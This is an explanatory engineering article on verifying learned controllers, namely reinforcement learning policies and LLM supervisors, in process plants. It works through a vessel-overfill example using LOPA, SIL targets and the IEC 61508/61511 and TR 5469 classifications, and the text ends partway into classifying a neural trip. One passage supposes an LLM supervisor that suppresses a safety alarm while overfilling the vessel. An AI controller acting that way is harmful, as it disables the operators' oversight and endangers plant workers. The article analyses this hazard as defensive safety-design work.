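# Applying industrial control verification to learned controllers in process plants

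## How a process plant is controlled and protected

A process plant makes products by heating, mixing, separating or reacting materials that flow through pipes and vessels. Oil refineries, chemical works, paper mills and breweries are all process plants. Instruments measure levels, temperatures, pressures and flows, and computers adjust valves, pumps and heaters in response. If this control fails, a vessel can overfill, overheat or burst, so plant owners also install independent equipment that shuts the process down. Industrial control verification means establishing that the control programs and protective equipment do what they should, both before start-up and throughout the plant's life. Engineers do this through risk analysis, review, testing and, less often, mathematical proof.

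These methods were developed for programs that one engineer writes and another can read. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training. It may be a neural network that has learned by trial and error in a simulator, or a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text and can also produce commands for a plant. Neither contains a line of code that a reviewer could identify as the rule for closing a valve. How much of established practice still applies depends partly on where the learned controller sits among the plant's other equipment.

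### An example vessel

A single vessel is enough to illustrate most of the problem. It is 10 m high and overflows at 10.0 m. A learned controller sets the inflow every 5 minutes, and the level rises at most 0.1 m per minute. The operating limit, which the controller should respect in normal running, is 8.5 m. At 9.0 m an independent trip closes a separate valve on the inlet. (A trip is an automatic action that stops equipment or shuts down a process.)

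The level can therefore rise by up to 0.5 m between decisions. A bad decision taken just below 8.5 m can raise the level almost to 9.0 m before the controller acts again. At the fastest possible rise, the level takes ten minutes to get from 9.0 m to the rim, so the trip's sensor, logic and valve must all act within that time.

### Feedback loops

A feedback loop measures a quantity, compares it with a desired value, the setpoint, and moves a valve or other device to reduce the difference. The usual rule for moving the valve is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. If e is the setpoint minus the measurement, the output u is

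u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e(t) dt + Kd·de(t)/dt

where the three constants are gains that an engineer tunes. Suppose the vessel's setpoint is 7.0 m, the level is 7.4 m and the proportional gain is 20% of valve opening per metre. The error is −0.4 m, and the proportional term closes the inlet valve by 8 percentage points. The integral term adds up past error, so that the valve keeps moving until no steady offset remains, for instance after someone starts drawing less liquid from the bottom. The derivative term responds to the speed of change and starts closing the valve while the level is still on its way up.

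PID is old, and nearly all regulatory controllers use it. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and pulp and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. *Control System Design* (Bernhardsson and Åström) gives 98% for the same survey and puts a standard plant control system at 500 to 10,000 loops. A learned controller running one vessel or column therefore works alongside hundreds or thousands of ordinary loops.

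Model predictive control (MPC) adds a forecast, computed from a model of the process. For the vessel, the model can be a single equation: the next level equals the present level plus the net inflow over the interval, divided by the vessel's cross-section. Every few minutes the program searches for the sequence of future inflows that keeps the predicted level closest to the setpoint without excessive valve movement, subject to a written constraint that the level stay below 8.5 m. It applies only the first inflow, then measures the level again and repeats the search. MPC usually sits above the PID loops and supplies their setpoints. Bernhardsson and Åström recall a remark from a 1989 conference that control without a forecast was like driving by the rear-view mirror, and that MPC would soon replace it. An engineer can read the model and constraints in MPC, which is not true of most learned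 controllers.

### Programmable logic controllers

Much of a plant's logic consists of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a pump may start or a valve must close. This logic usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs its program in repeated scan cycles. Darvas, Blanco Viñuela and Majzik describe the steps of a cycle in *What Is Special About PLC Software Model Checking?*, a 2017 paper from CERN and the Budapest University of Technology and Economics. The PLC samples the physical inputs and holds their values fixed in memory, executes the user's code on those values, and then sends the results to the physical outputs. If a tank's level changes while the code is running, the change has no effect until the next cycle, so every line of the program uses the same input values. On Siemens PLCs, an error-handling block runs if a cycle exceeds its set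 length.

PLC programs are also simpler than most other software. They have no graphical interfaces or large data structures, and they reserve all their memory before they start. Darvas and colleagues argue that this simplicity makes model checking, an exhaustive computer search for violations of a stated requirement, feasible for PLC programs, though it is too difficult for most software.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standardises the programming languages in IEC 61131-3. The current edition, IEC (2025), specifies one textual language, structured text, and two graphical ones, ladder diagram and function block diagram. It also specifies sequential function chart, which organises a program into steps. The previous edition, IEC (2013), still included Instruction List, a low-level language that engineers will continue to encounter in older plants. Manufacturers add their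 own dialects.

Ladder logic imitates the wiring diagrams of electrical relays. Each rung runs from a power rail on the left to a coil on the right, through contacts that pass or block the current. A rung for filling the vessel might look like this:

```
|---[ FILL_REQUEST ]---[ LEVEL_OK ]---( INLET_VALVE )---|
```

It means "If filling is requested and the level is OK, energise the inlet valve." Contacts in a row mean *and*, while contacts on parallel branches mean *or*. The input is LEVEL_OK rather than LEVEL_HIGH so that a cut wire or a dead power supply has the same effect as a full vessel. The sensor sends the signal only while the level is below the limit, and the valve closes when the signal stops. Engineers call this de-energise to trip. *Control systems*, an old, undated guidance page from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommends it to reduce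 dangerous sensor failures.

The rung is an interlock, a fixed rule that prevents or forces an action when a stated plant condition holds. It resets itself, so the valve reopens as soon as the level falls if the request is still present. HSE accepts self-resetting for interlocks that only block a dangerous command. For trips, which act after the plant has passed a safe limit, it wants a specific justification for any automatic reset. A programmer would therefore add a latch to a trip rung, so that the valve stays shut until a person finds out why the level was high.

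### Layers of protection

Any one of these devices can fail, so engineers arrange several in sequence, each able to stop an accident that the previous one let through. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2009), a reprint of the first edition (2003) of the process industry's safety standard, defines a protection layer as "any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation". The best protection comes before any of these layers, in a process design that cannot produce the hazard. For example, a vessel needs no overfill trip if its entire supply is too small to fill it.

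The basic process control system handles ordinary control. It consists of the loops and PLC programs that keep the plant at its setpoints, including the vessel's learned controller. HSE notes that plants install the system mainly for economic reasons. Analysts should treat its failure as part of how an accident starts.

The next layer is the alarm and the operator who responds to it. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* divides this layer into a sensor, an alarm annunciator, a human response, and a device the operator acts through, such as a valve. The layer fails if any of them fails. If the vessel's alarm sounded at 8.5 m while the level was rising at its fastest rate, an operator would have five minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and close a valve before the trip operated. That is feasible on a quiet shift, but dozens of alarms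 may arrive together in a serious upset. HSE therefore asks for alarm displays that stay readable when many alarms are active and for a simple, unvarying written response to each safety alarm.

The safety instrumented system brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is passed, without needing a human decision. It consists of sensors, a logic solver (often a PLC built for safety duty) and final elements, usually valves. On the vessel, it closes the separate inlet valve when the level reaches 9.0 m. A demand is an event that requires the system to act, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average probability that it fails to do so. A risk calculation determines which of four safety integrity levels (SIL) the safety function must meet, with SIL 4 the strictest. Under the 2003 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards, designers must normally also provide a manual control,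 such as an emergency stop button, that operates the final elements without going through the logic solver.

If the trip fails, relief valves and containment can still limit the harm. A relief valve opens when the pressure inside a vessel overcomes a spring, so it needs no electricity or software. It does not help when a vessel overflows, and the last physical barrier is then a bund, a wall or bank around the vessel that holds the spilt liquid. After the bund, the remaining protections are evacuating the site and warning the public.

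### Why protection has its own sensors and valves

The layers' risk reductions multiply only if the layers fail independently. Suppose one level transmitter serves both the vessel's controller and its trip, and it sticks at 7.0 m. The controller keeps filling the vessel because the reading is low, and the trip doesn't act because the reading never reaches 9.0 m. The same fault creates the need for the trip and disables it. A shared valve that jams open or a shared processor that fails has the same effect.

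The Bureau of Indian Standards text bars designers from using one device for both control and safety where its failure would upset control and thereby call on the safety function, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. If the plant has not qualified its ordinary control system to the safety standard, as is usually the case, that system must be separate enough not to compromise the safety system. The rule still allows data to pass between them. HSE recommends comparing the two systems' readings, which is a good way to discover that a transmitter has drifted.

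Another reason to use a separate valve is that a control valve normally operates partly open, and designers should not assume that it will shut off flow completely. HSE adds that valves and other actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip.

Two devices with no parts in common can also fail from the same cause. They may use the same air supply or signal cable, or a technician may calibrate both from the same incorrect sheet. A sticky product that plugs the safety system's sensors may also plug the relief valve. Designers look for such common causes and address them by placing devices apart, giving them separate utilities and using different technologies.

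### Random failures and systematic faults

Safety engineers divide failures by origin because the remedies differ. Random hardware failures result from wear or degradation, such as a corroded relay contact or aging electronics in a transmitter. Nobody can predict when a particular unit will fail, but a large population fails at a steady, measurable rate. Redundant channels, automatic diagnostics and periodic tests all help. For example, a plant can install three sensors and let any two of them trigger the trip.

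A systematic failure follows from a mistake in the specification, design, installation, operation or software. The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines it as related "in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the procedures or something similar can remove, so replacing a part with an identical one does not help. Darvas and colleagues give the example of a line of Siemens code that adds 1 to 50,000 and stores the result in a 32-bit variable. On the same hardware, the result is 50,001 when the code is compiled in the older development environment and −15,535 when it is compiled in the newer one. The error recurs in every scan cycle on every PLC that runs the program, and nobody could have predicted it from failure-rate tables.

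A neural network's mistakes are largely of this second kind. Given the same readings, three identical copies will calculate the same wrong inflow, so the redundancy that works for sensors achieves little. LLM errors are harder to classify. The same prompt can produce different answers, which looks random, but nothing has worn out, and only a change to the model, the prompt or the surrounding software removes the error. These errors are closer to the systematic kind, and calculations based on component failure rates do not apply to them.

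Two standards organise the defences against both, and IEC 61508 is the general one. The draft scope of its third edition, given in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, covers all electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, whatever their use. Part 1 contains the general requirements, Part 2 covers hardware, Part 3 covers software, and the remaining parts contain definitions and guidance. Voting on the new Part 1, which includes a clarification on artificial intelligence, closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The third edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page, and the 2010 edition remains current until then.

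IEC 61511 adapts the general standard, IEC 61508, to process plants. Broadly, manufacturers of safety devices work to IEC 61508, while the people who design, integrate and use safety systems in a plant work to IEC 61511 (IEC, 2017). The second edition of IEC 61511 dates from 2016, was amended in 2017, and was still the edition in the set that IEC (2026) issued in February. It covers the whole life of a safety instrumented system, from hazard analysis to decommissioning. However, its programming rules apply only to restricted languages such as ladder diagram, under a clause quoted in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016). Anyone who writes safety functions in a general-purpose language such as C++ must follow Part 3 of IEC 61508. Neural networks and the software around them are normally written in general-purpose languages.

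### Learned controllers and their authority

A learned controller can have different levels of authority over the plant. If it only gives advice, its output appears on a screen and an operator decides whether to follow it. If it changes setpoints, its output goes to existing loops, which still move the valves. If it controls the valves directly, there is no conventional loop between it and the equipment. A reinforcement learning system controlled a distillation column this way at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan. HSE made the same distinction long ago. It described expert systems as normally operator support tools, but considered a "learning system" in direct control of a process novel and in need of its own risk assessment.

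The grades can overlap in practice, since an operator who accepts every recommendation has in effect let the learned controller choose the setpoints. A PID loop gives some protection if the learned controller stops responding, because it keeps holding the last setpoint, but it gives none against a bad setpoint. If the setpoint is 9.5 m, the loop will fill the vessel steadily until the trip operates. When the learned controller sets the valve directly, there is no loop to hold the level if it freezes, so the valve stays where it was and the level drifts. In all of these arrangements, the safety instrumented system can be kept inaccessible to the learned controller.

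A reinforcement learning policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns measurements into an action. During training, a program runs the policy through many simulated episodes and scores each step with a reward, for example a small penalty for distance from the setpoint and a large one for passing 8.5 m. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected total reward, usually counting later rewards less than earlier ones. The weights normally stay fixed in operation. Every 5 minutes, the program collects the level and the flows into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer outputs a number, which the program scales to an inflow. The calculation takes a fraction of a second and involves no search. It contains no explicit limit at 8.5 m, although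 the penalties in training influenced the weights. Unless someone checks, it is unknown whether the policy keeps the level within this limit in a situation that the simulator never produced.

An LLM supervisor changes setpoints or selects procedures above conventional loops. A program assembles a prompt from recent measurements, alarms, operating instructions and the goal. The LLM produces its answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution, and the program extracts a setpoint or procedure name from the text. In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) treat the LLM as a slow outer loop that acts every few seconds or minutes above a fast inner loop working in milliseconds. If a call to the LLM fails, the last setpoint stays in force. They model a plausible but wrong answer as the ideal setpoint plus an error.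 If that error is bounded with high probability and the inner loop tolerates disturbances, the plant stays within a correspondingly wider band. They offer this as a design template, not a theorem, and someone must justify the assumed error bound for each model and plant. The LLM's answer is also based on measurements taken before it began to compute, which may be out of date when the answer arrives. On the example vessel, a setpoint that takes two minutes to arrive may be based on a level reading that is already 0.2 m too low.

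## Working out how much protection the controller needs around it

Engineers use the likely failure rates of the controller and the other protection layers to calculate how reliable a trip must be. They first use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to list what can go wrong, then a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to quantify the serious cases.

### Finding what can go wrong

A HAZOP is a series of meetings in which operators, process engineers and control engineers work through the plant drawings, one vessel or section of pipe at a time. They state what the section should do and combine each of its quantities with guide words such as no, more, less, reverse, early and late. For the example vessel, "more flow" means too much inflow, which could happen if a control valve jams open, a level transmitter reads low or the controller commands too much flow. The team records each cause, its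 consequences and the existing safeguards. If the vessel holds a flammable liquid, the consequence is an overflow that may catch fire, and the safeguards are the alarm at 8.5 m and the trip at 9.0 m.

IEC requires the hazard analysis to cover start-up, shutdown, maintenance and upsets as well as normal running. This matters more with a learned controller, because a policy trained mostly on steady running may behave quite differently during start-up.

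Guide words suit flows and temperatures better than decisions. For decisions, the team can use a checklist from system-theoretic process analysis, a method that treats accidents as failures of control. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies the checklist to software with machine learning components. The analyst considers what happens if a control action is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. For an LLM supervisor on the vessel, an absent action could be a call that times out, and a mistimed one could be a lower setpoint that arrives after the level has passed 8.5 m. The paper's worked example also treats data scientists' changes to an LLM as control actions. A plant could do the same, since retraining can introduce a hazard that the old policy lacked.

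The team can enter "controller requests too much inflow" as a cause, but it usually cannot trace that cause any further. With a PID loop, it would check the gains, the transmitter and the valve. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, warns that an AI algorithm inherits the imperfections of its data and that its decisions may be hard to explain. In the next step, the team therefore has to estimate how often the failure will occur without knowing its mechanism.

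### Putting numbers on a scenario

LOPA takes one cause and one consequence at a time. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the cause by the probability that each layer fails, and by the probability of any other condition that the harm depends on:

accident frequency = cause frequency × P(layer 1 fails) × P(layer 2 fails) × … × P(other conditions)

A layer gets credit only if someone designed it to stop this particular accident and it works independently of the cause and the other layers. The plant must also be able to test the layer and show the records.

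The analyst then compares the result with a tolerable frequency. Some countries set numerical limits for people outside the plant, while the United States lets companies choose their own, according to Ed Marszal in a podcast by his safety consultancy, Kenexis. Marszal has contributed since 1994 to ISA 84, an American committee for the process safety standard.

Suppose the vessel's owner tolerates one fatal fire in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year. An ordinary level loop starts an overfill 0.1 times a year. Operators fail to respond correctly to the alarm one time in ten, which is HSE's typical figure for a well-designed system. One overflow in five ignites while people are nearby. Without a trip, the frequency of a fatal fire is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 a year. That is 200 times the tolerable frequency, so the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) must be no more than 0.005.

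Now suppose a learned controller replaces the loop and starts one overfill a year.

| | Ordinary loop | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Demands on the protection, per year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operator response fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ignition with people present | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fire frequency without the trip, per year | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Tolerable frequency, per year | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Highest acceptable PFD for the trip | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
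| Required integrity level | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |

The last row comes from the IEC's bands for safety functions. The last column of the next table applies to functions that act often or continuously.

| Level | PFD | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
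| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A controller that fails ten times as often needs a trip that is ten times as reliable. Other causes of overfilling count towards the same tolerable frequency, so if a blocked outlet also starts 0.1 overfills a year, the trip on the ordinary loop needs a probability of failure on demand of 0.0025 instead of 0.005.

These targets look more exact than they are. The Process Improvement Institute warns that a LOPA factor can be ten times too high or too low, so 0.01 could really be 0.1 or 0.001. It attributes nearly all of this variation to how well a company controls human error in maintenance, engineering and similar work.

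### Limits on credit for ordinary control

The 0.1 failures a year for the ordinary loop is a convention. Under clause 8.2.2 of the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the dangerous failure rate of a basic process control system that starts an accident "shall not be assumed to be <10⁻⁵ per hour". Over the 8,760 hours in a year, this comes to about 0.09 failures, which most companies round to 0.1.

Marszal considers the figure pessimistic for hardware, pointing out in the Kenexis podcast that a small plant with 100 loops would have ten such failures a year. He still defends the limit because 10⁻⁵ per hour is the lower boundary of SIL 1 for a function that works continuously. Anyone who claims a better rate is therefore claiming a safety-critical controller, and must design, test and maintain it as one. He adds that plants often change ordinary loops without formal review or leave them in manual, and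 that hardware failure rates do not include these errors.

Ordinary control can also count as a protection layer, for example when a separate loop opens a drain valve at high level. Clause 9.3.2 caps the credit at a tenfold risk reduction, and a larger claim requires a system designed and managed to the standard. The first edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted, required the factor to be "below 10". Under the 2016 edition, an analyst may count at most two such layers, or only one other layer if the control system started the accident.

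In a second Kenexis episode, Marszal illustrates this with a furnace that heats liquid in tubes. A flow loop fails and the tubes begin to overheat. The control system sounds an alarm for the operator, and a separate function in the same system turns the burner down to minimum flame. The analyst cannot credit both the alarm and the burner function, because the failed loop already counts as one of the two items allowed. Marszal bases the limit of two on fault tree analysis, which traces how combinations of component failures lead to an accident. Two layers that share only a processor can reduce risk a hundredfold, but three cannot reduce it a thousandfold because they share the processor.

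These rules already assume that the ordinary controller fails dangerously about once a decade, and the calculation does not depend on how the controller works. A neural network can therefore replace a PID loop without invalidating the method. But 10⁻⁵ per hour is the lowest dangerous failure rate that an analyst may claim. Installing a learned controller in the ordinary control system does not by itself justify claiming that rate, and if the real rate is higher, the analyst must use the higher figure.

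The limit on counting layers also affects checks on the controller's output. For the vessel, the learned controller starts the accident, and the one available credit goes to the alarm, which passes through the ordinary control system. Suppose the owner adds an action gate, a program that rejects excessive inflows before they reach the valve. If the gate runs in the same control system, the analyst can't count it as another layer. The analyst can instead treat the controller and gate as one source of demands and, with evidence, claim a lower demand rate for the pair, but no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour.

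### How reliable the trip can be

A broken trip can look healthy. If its valve has seized open, nobody notices until a test or a demand. Suppose dangerous hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, and technicians test the trip every T hours and repair whatever they find. At time t after a test, the probability that the trip has failed is about λt, as long as this is small. It rises from zero to λT, and its average is

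PFD = λT/2

If λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour for the sensor, logic and valve together, and they are tested once a year, the PFD is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044. This just meets the target of 0.005 for the ordinary loop. Testing every two years would raise the PFD to 0.0088, which is still in the SIL 2 band but misses the target.

To meet the learned controller's target of 0.0005, technicians would have to test the single channel every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks. The IEC also normally requires a SIL 3 function to keep working after one hardware fault. The owner could add a second complete channel, with its own sensor, logic and valve, so that either one can stop the inflow. If the channels failed independently, the probability that both had failed at time t would be (λt)², which averages λ²T²/3, or 0.000026. This is more than the square of the single-channel average because the two channels'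 failure probabilities peak together, just before the next test. Staggering the tests reduces the effect.

However, some failures disable both channels at once. Frozen sensing lines or a bad batch of valve seals could do this. Engineers represent such failures by β, the fraction of dangerous failures that affect both channels:

PFD = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With β = 0.1, independent failures contribute 0.00002 and common-cause failures 0.00044, so common cause accounts for about 95% of the total of 0.00046. The second channel reduces the PFD by a factor of ten, whereas fully independent channels would reduce it by a factor of 170. In this simple model, a third identical channel would not reduce the 0.00044. The owner would gain more from a different type of sensor or valve, which lowers β. An annex of IEC 61508 Part 6, already included in the draft of IEC (1997), gives fuller procedures and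 tables.

The formulas cover only random hardware failures. If an engineer sets both channels to trip at 10.5 m on a vessel that overflows at 10.0 m, neither will prevent an overflow, whatever the calculated PFD.

### Low and high demand

HSE places the boundary between low and high demand at one demand a year. Engineers use the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for low-demand functions and dangerous failures per hour for high-demand or continuous ones.

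The difference matters because multiplying the demand rate by the PFD overestimates the accident rate when demands are frequent. Suppose a poor controller started an overfill every month and the operators stopped none of them. For the single-channel trip, the multiplication gives 12 × 0.0044, or 0.053 failures to act a year. But the trip breaks only 0.0088 times a year, so its failures cannot cause accidents more often than that. A demand nearly always reveals the fault before the yearly test does, so the test achieves little, and the trip's own failure rate determines the accident rate. At 10⁻⁶ per hour, the trip that qualified for SIL 2 by its PFD reaches only SIL 1.

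In the example, the learned controller starts one overfill a year and the operators stop nine out of ten, so the trip has to act about once in ten years. This keeps the trip in low-demand mode, but only as long as the operators' layer works.

### When layers fail together

LOPA multiplies the failure probabilities of the protection layers, which assumes the layers are independent. IEC therefore requires designers to check for common causes of failure among the protection layers, and between them and the control system. A learned controller can introduce common causes that a PID loop does not have.

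Shared instruments are a familiar problem. Suppose the vessel's alarm uses the same level transmitter as the controller, and a low reading from that transmitter causes a fifth of all overfills, during which the alarm never sounds. The probability that the operators fail to respond rises from 0.1 to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, and the trip on the ordinary loop then needs a PFD of 0.0018 instead of 0.005. Processors raise a similar problem. In the second Kenexis episode, Marszal rejects the common belief that a standby processor makes a control system redundant. The standby takes over only if the system detects that the first processor has failed. This is a serious gap for a learned controller, because a computer that is running normally can still produce a bad action.

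A plant model can also be a common cause of failure, because one error can weaken every layer designed with it, even if the layers share no equipment. Engineers might use one simulator to train the policy, set the limits in the action gate and choose the alarm and trip levels. Suppose the simulator limits the rise in level to 0.1 m per minute, but a new pump allows 0.2 m per minute. The controller can then raise the level by 1.0 m between decisions, instead of 0.5 m. Operators have two and a half minutes between the alarm and the trip, instead of the intended five, and the trip has five minutes before the vessel overflows, instead of ten.

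Experiments can hide the effects of an inaccurate plant model. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested LLM supervisors on a simulated reactor and distillation column. One of its action gates predicted the result of each proposed action with a digital twin, a running model of the plant. The twin matched the simulated plant exactly. This allowed a clean comparison of gates, but the results don't show how well the gate would work with an inaccurate model.

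A controller that also manages alarms can directly weaken the operators' layer of protection. Plants suppress some alarms on purpose to prevent floods, and HSE asks for controls that bring suppressed alarms back when they matter. If an LLM supervisor misreads a rising level as a sensor fault, keeps filling the vessel and suppresses the alarm for the same reason, the operators' probability of failure is close to 1, and the trip on the ordinary loop would need a PFD of 0.0005. Losing the alarm has the same effect on the PFD target as making the controller fail ten times as often. The simplest remedy is to deny the supervisor access to the alarms that the analysis credits.

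Operators can also lose practice. The figure of 0.1 is for operators who know the vessel and can take over within minutes. After a year in which the learned controller has handled every disturbance, some may never have brought the level down by hand. If operators fail three times in ten, the trip on the ordinary loop needs a PFD of 0.0017. Regular drills would help, and their results would give the analyst better evidence of the failure rate than a general table.

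Operators may also rely on AI to understand what is happening in the plant. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts where leaking gas will spread and shows the result to operators, while a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of it. A wrong prediction cannot disable the shutdown, but it could mislead the operators, so an analyst should not credit the prediction and the operators' response as separate layers of protection.

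### Estimating how often a learned controller causes a demand

The assumed figure of one demand a year for the learned controller is the weakest number in the calculation. For a conventional loop, engineers can draw on experience with thousands of similar transmitters, valves and processors, but a trained policy is often the only one of its kind, and retraining replaces it with another. A policy would have to operate for decades to support a claim of 0.1 demands a year.

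Simulation is quicker, but its results depend on the choice of cases. A policy that makes the same mistake whenever certain conditions arise causes demands as often as those conditions arise. If it mishandles half of all start-ups and the plant starts up twice a year, it causes one demand a year during start-up and perhaps none at other times. A thousand simulated hours of steady running would miss this fault. If the plant later starts up every month, the rate rises to six a year with no change to the controller.

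A learned controller can also reduce demands. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios in a simulated plant with 11 independent safety functions that the LLM could not bypass. Without an LLM, 18 of the scenarios ended in a plant stop. With three of the four models they tested, configurations that checked the LLM's actions cut this to between 5 and 8. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops when the only check was whether the command was executable, 15 when another LLM judged its actions, and 7 when fixed rules did. The demand rate therefore depends on how the model's actions are checked as well as on the model. These figures are not themselves demand rates, because every scenario began with a fault, which leaves out any problems an LLM might cause in a healthy plant, and because the stops include runs in which the simulation failed numerically.

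Even a correct yearly average can mislead if demands cluster. Learned controllers are most likely to go wrong in conditions that were rare in training, such as power dips, unusual feedstock and restarts after repairs. Operators are also busiest in these conditions, and instruments are less reliable. Suppose the vessel's learned controller still causes one demand a year on average, but half of these demands come during upsets, when operators miss the alarm eight times in ten instead of one in ten. The operators' overall probability of failure is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. The trip therefore needs a PFD of 0.00011, almost at the boundary of SIL 4, rather than the 0.0005 given by the simple multiplication. An analyst can avoid this error by treating upsets as a separate scenario, with their own demand rate and little or no credit for the operators.

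IEC requires the plant to compare how often each safety function has to act in operation with the rate the risk assessment assumed. If the owner installed the learned controller assuming it would be as good as the old loop, the trip should have to act about once in 100 years. If it acts in the first year, either something with a 1% chance has happened or the assumption was wrong. The owner should then redo the analysis with a higher demand rate before relying on the same trip for another year.

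## Deciding whether a learned component may carry a safety function

The example vessel does not need a trained network inside the trip itself, because a level switch at 9.0 m is enough. A designer might be more tempted to use one where no single instrument shows the danger, as in a reactor whose temperatures form a recognisable pattern some minutes before the reaction runs away. Under the standards in force in December 2026, the designer has an established way to do this only if engineers can develop and check the network by the methods they already use for other safety software, which is possible for few networks.

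### The 2010 edition of IEC 61508

Engineers cannot measure in advance how often a mistake in a specification or program will cause a failure. In its draft of Part 1 for the next edition of IEC 61508, IEC (2025) accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but still lets designers claim the target failure rate if they meet all the standard's requirements. The 2010 edition works the same way.

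For software, many of these requirements are tables in Part 3 that grade techniques for each SIL. The software architecture table includes "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The 2010 edition makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. A designer who uses it at those levels should justify the choice and get the assessor's agreement.

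This row concerns AI that helps a running system predict and correct its own faults. It does not cover a network that decides when to close a valve, though engineers sometimes cite it as a ban on all AI. The technical report *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) lists the row as under review for future editions, so it may change.

The ordinary rows in Part 3 are harder for a neural trip to satisfy. They call for designers to trace each safety requirement to the software that meets it, follow a coding standard, analyse the code and test its structure. An engineer can do all of this for a ladder rung in an afternoon, but it is unclear what most of these tasks would involve for a table of 50,000 trained weights.

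### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 is informative and sets no requirements, so a plant cannot comply with it as it would with IEC 61508. It mainly offers a way to sort AI components by technology class and usage level.

A component is in class I if it "is developed and reviewed using existing functional safety International Standards". It is in class II if it "cannot be fully developed and reviewed" that way, but designers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It is in class III if existing standards do not suffice and no additional methods can establish the properties it needs.

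ISO/IEC allows a trained model into class I when engineers can analyse and verify its parameters after training. For example, a plant might calculate a level from two pressure readings, using a formula whose two coefficients were fitted to recorded data. Engineers can compare the coefficients with the liquid's density and check the formula over the whole range. ISO/IEC considers neural networks to be often too complex for such verification. One component can also contain elements of different classes. The C++ library that multiplies the numbers may be in class I while the network that uses it is in class II or III.

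The usage level depends on the component's role. The definitions below are condensed from clause 6, and the plant examples are new.

| Level | Role of the AI | Plant example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network that trips a reactor |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A network that looks for signs of a sticking trip valve |
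| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An LLM that writes the trip's program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An LLM that writes a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the trip must act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A sales forecast on a separate computer |

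The level can depend on how much the plant relies on the component. If technicians treat the valve diagnosis as extra information, a missed fault does little harm. If they postpone the yearly trip test because the network found nothing wrong, the trip's reliability depends on the network.

Together, the class and level lead to a short decision procedure:

1. Decide whether the component could affect a safety function, including by creating more demands. If it could not, show why (level D). Existing standards are then enough, whatever the class.
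2. If it could, decide whether engineers can develop and review it fully under existing standards. If so, it is in class I, and they should do that.
3. If they cannot, list the properties that the component needs and look for additional methods that establish them. If suitable methods exist, the component is in class II, and the designers must apply them as well as the existing standards.
4. If no such methods exist, the component is in class III. ISO/IEC knew of no adequate set of methods for class III at levels A1 to C in 2024. The owner should redesign the plant so that the component is at level D, or leave it out.

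At levels A1 to C, the classification table allows learning only during development. A controller that keeps adjusting its weights in the plant therefore has to be at level D.

### Four components classified

| Component | Level | Likely class | Way forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural trip | A1 | II at best | Find and apply additional methods |
| Neural level controller with an independent trip | C | II or III | Justify its demand rate, or restrict it and argue for D |
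| LLM supervisor | C | III | Restrict it and argue for D |
| LLM that writes safety code | B1 | III | Verify the code without relying on the LLM |

**Neural trip.** One of ISO/IEC's worked examples at level A1 is a camera network that detects pedestrians for a car. ISO/IEC places it in class II because methods are available for the properties it needs. A network that detects a runaway reaction has far fewer inputs, which makes it easier to analyse, but relevant data are scarcer because a well-run reactor may never have had a runaway. ISO/IEC warns that "what is not in the data cannot be learned", so the team would have to simulate most of the dangerous cases and justify the simulator.

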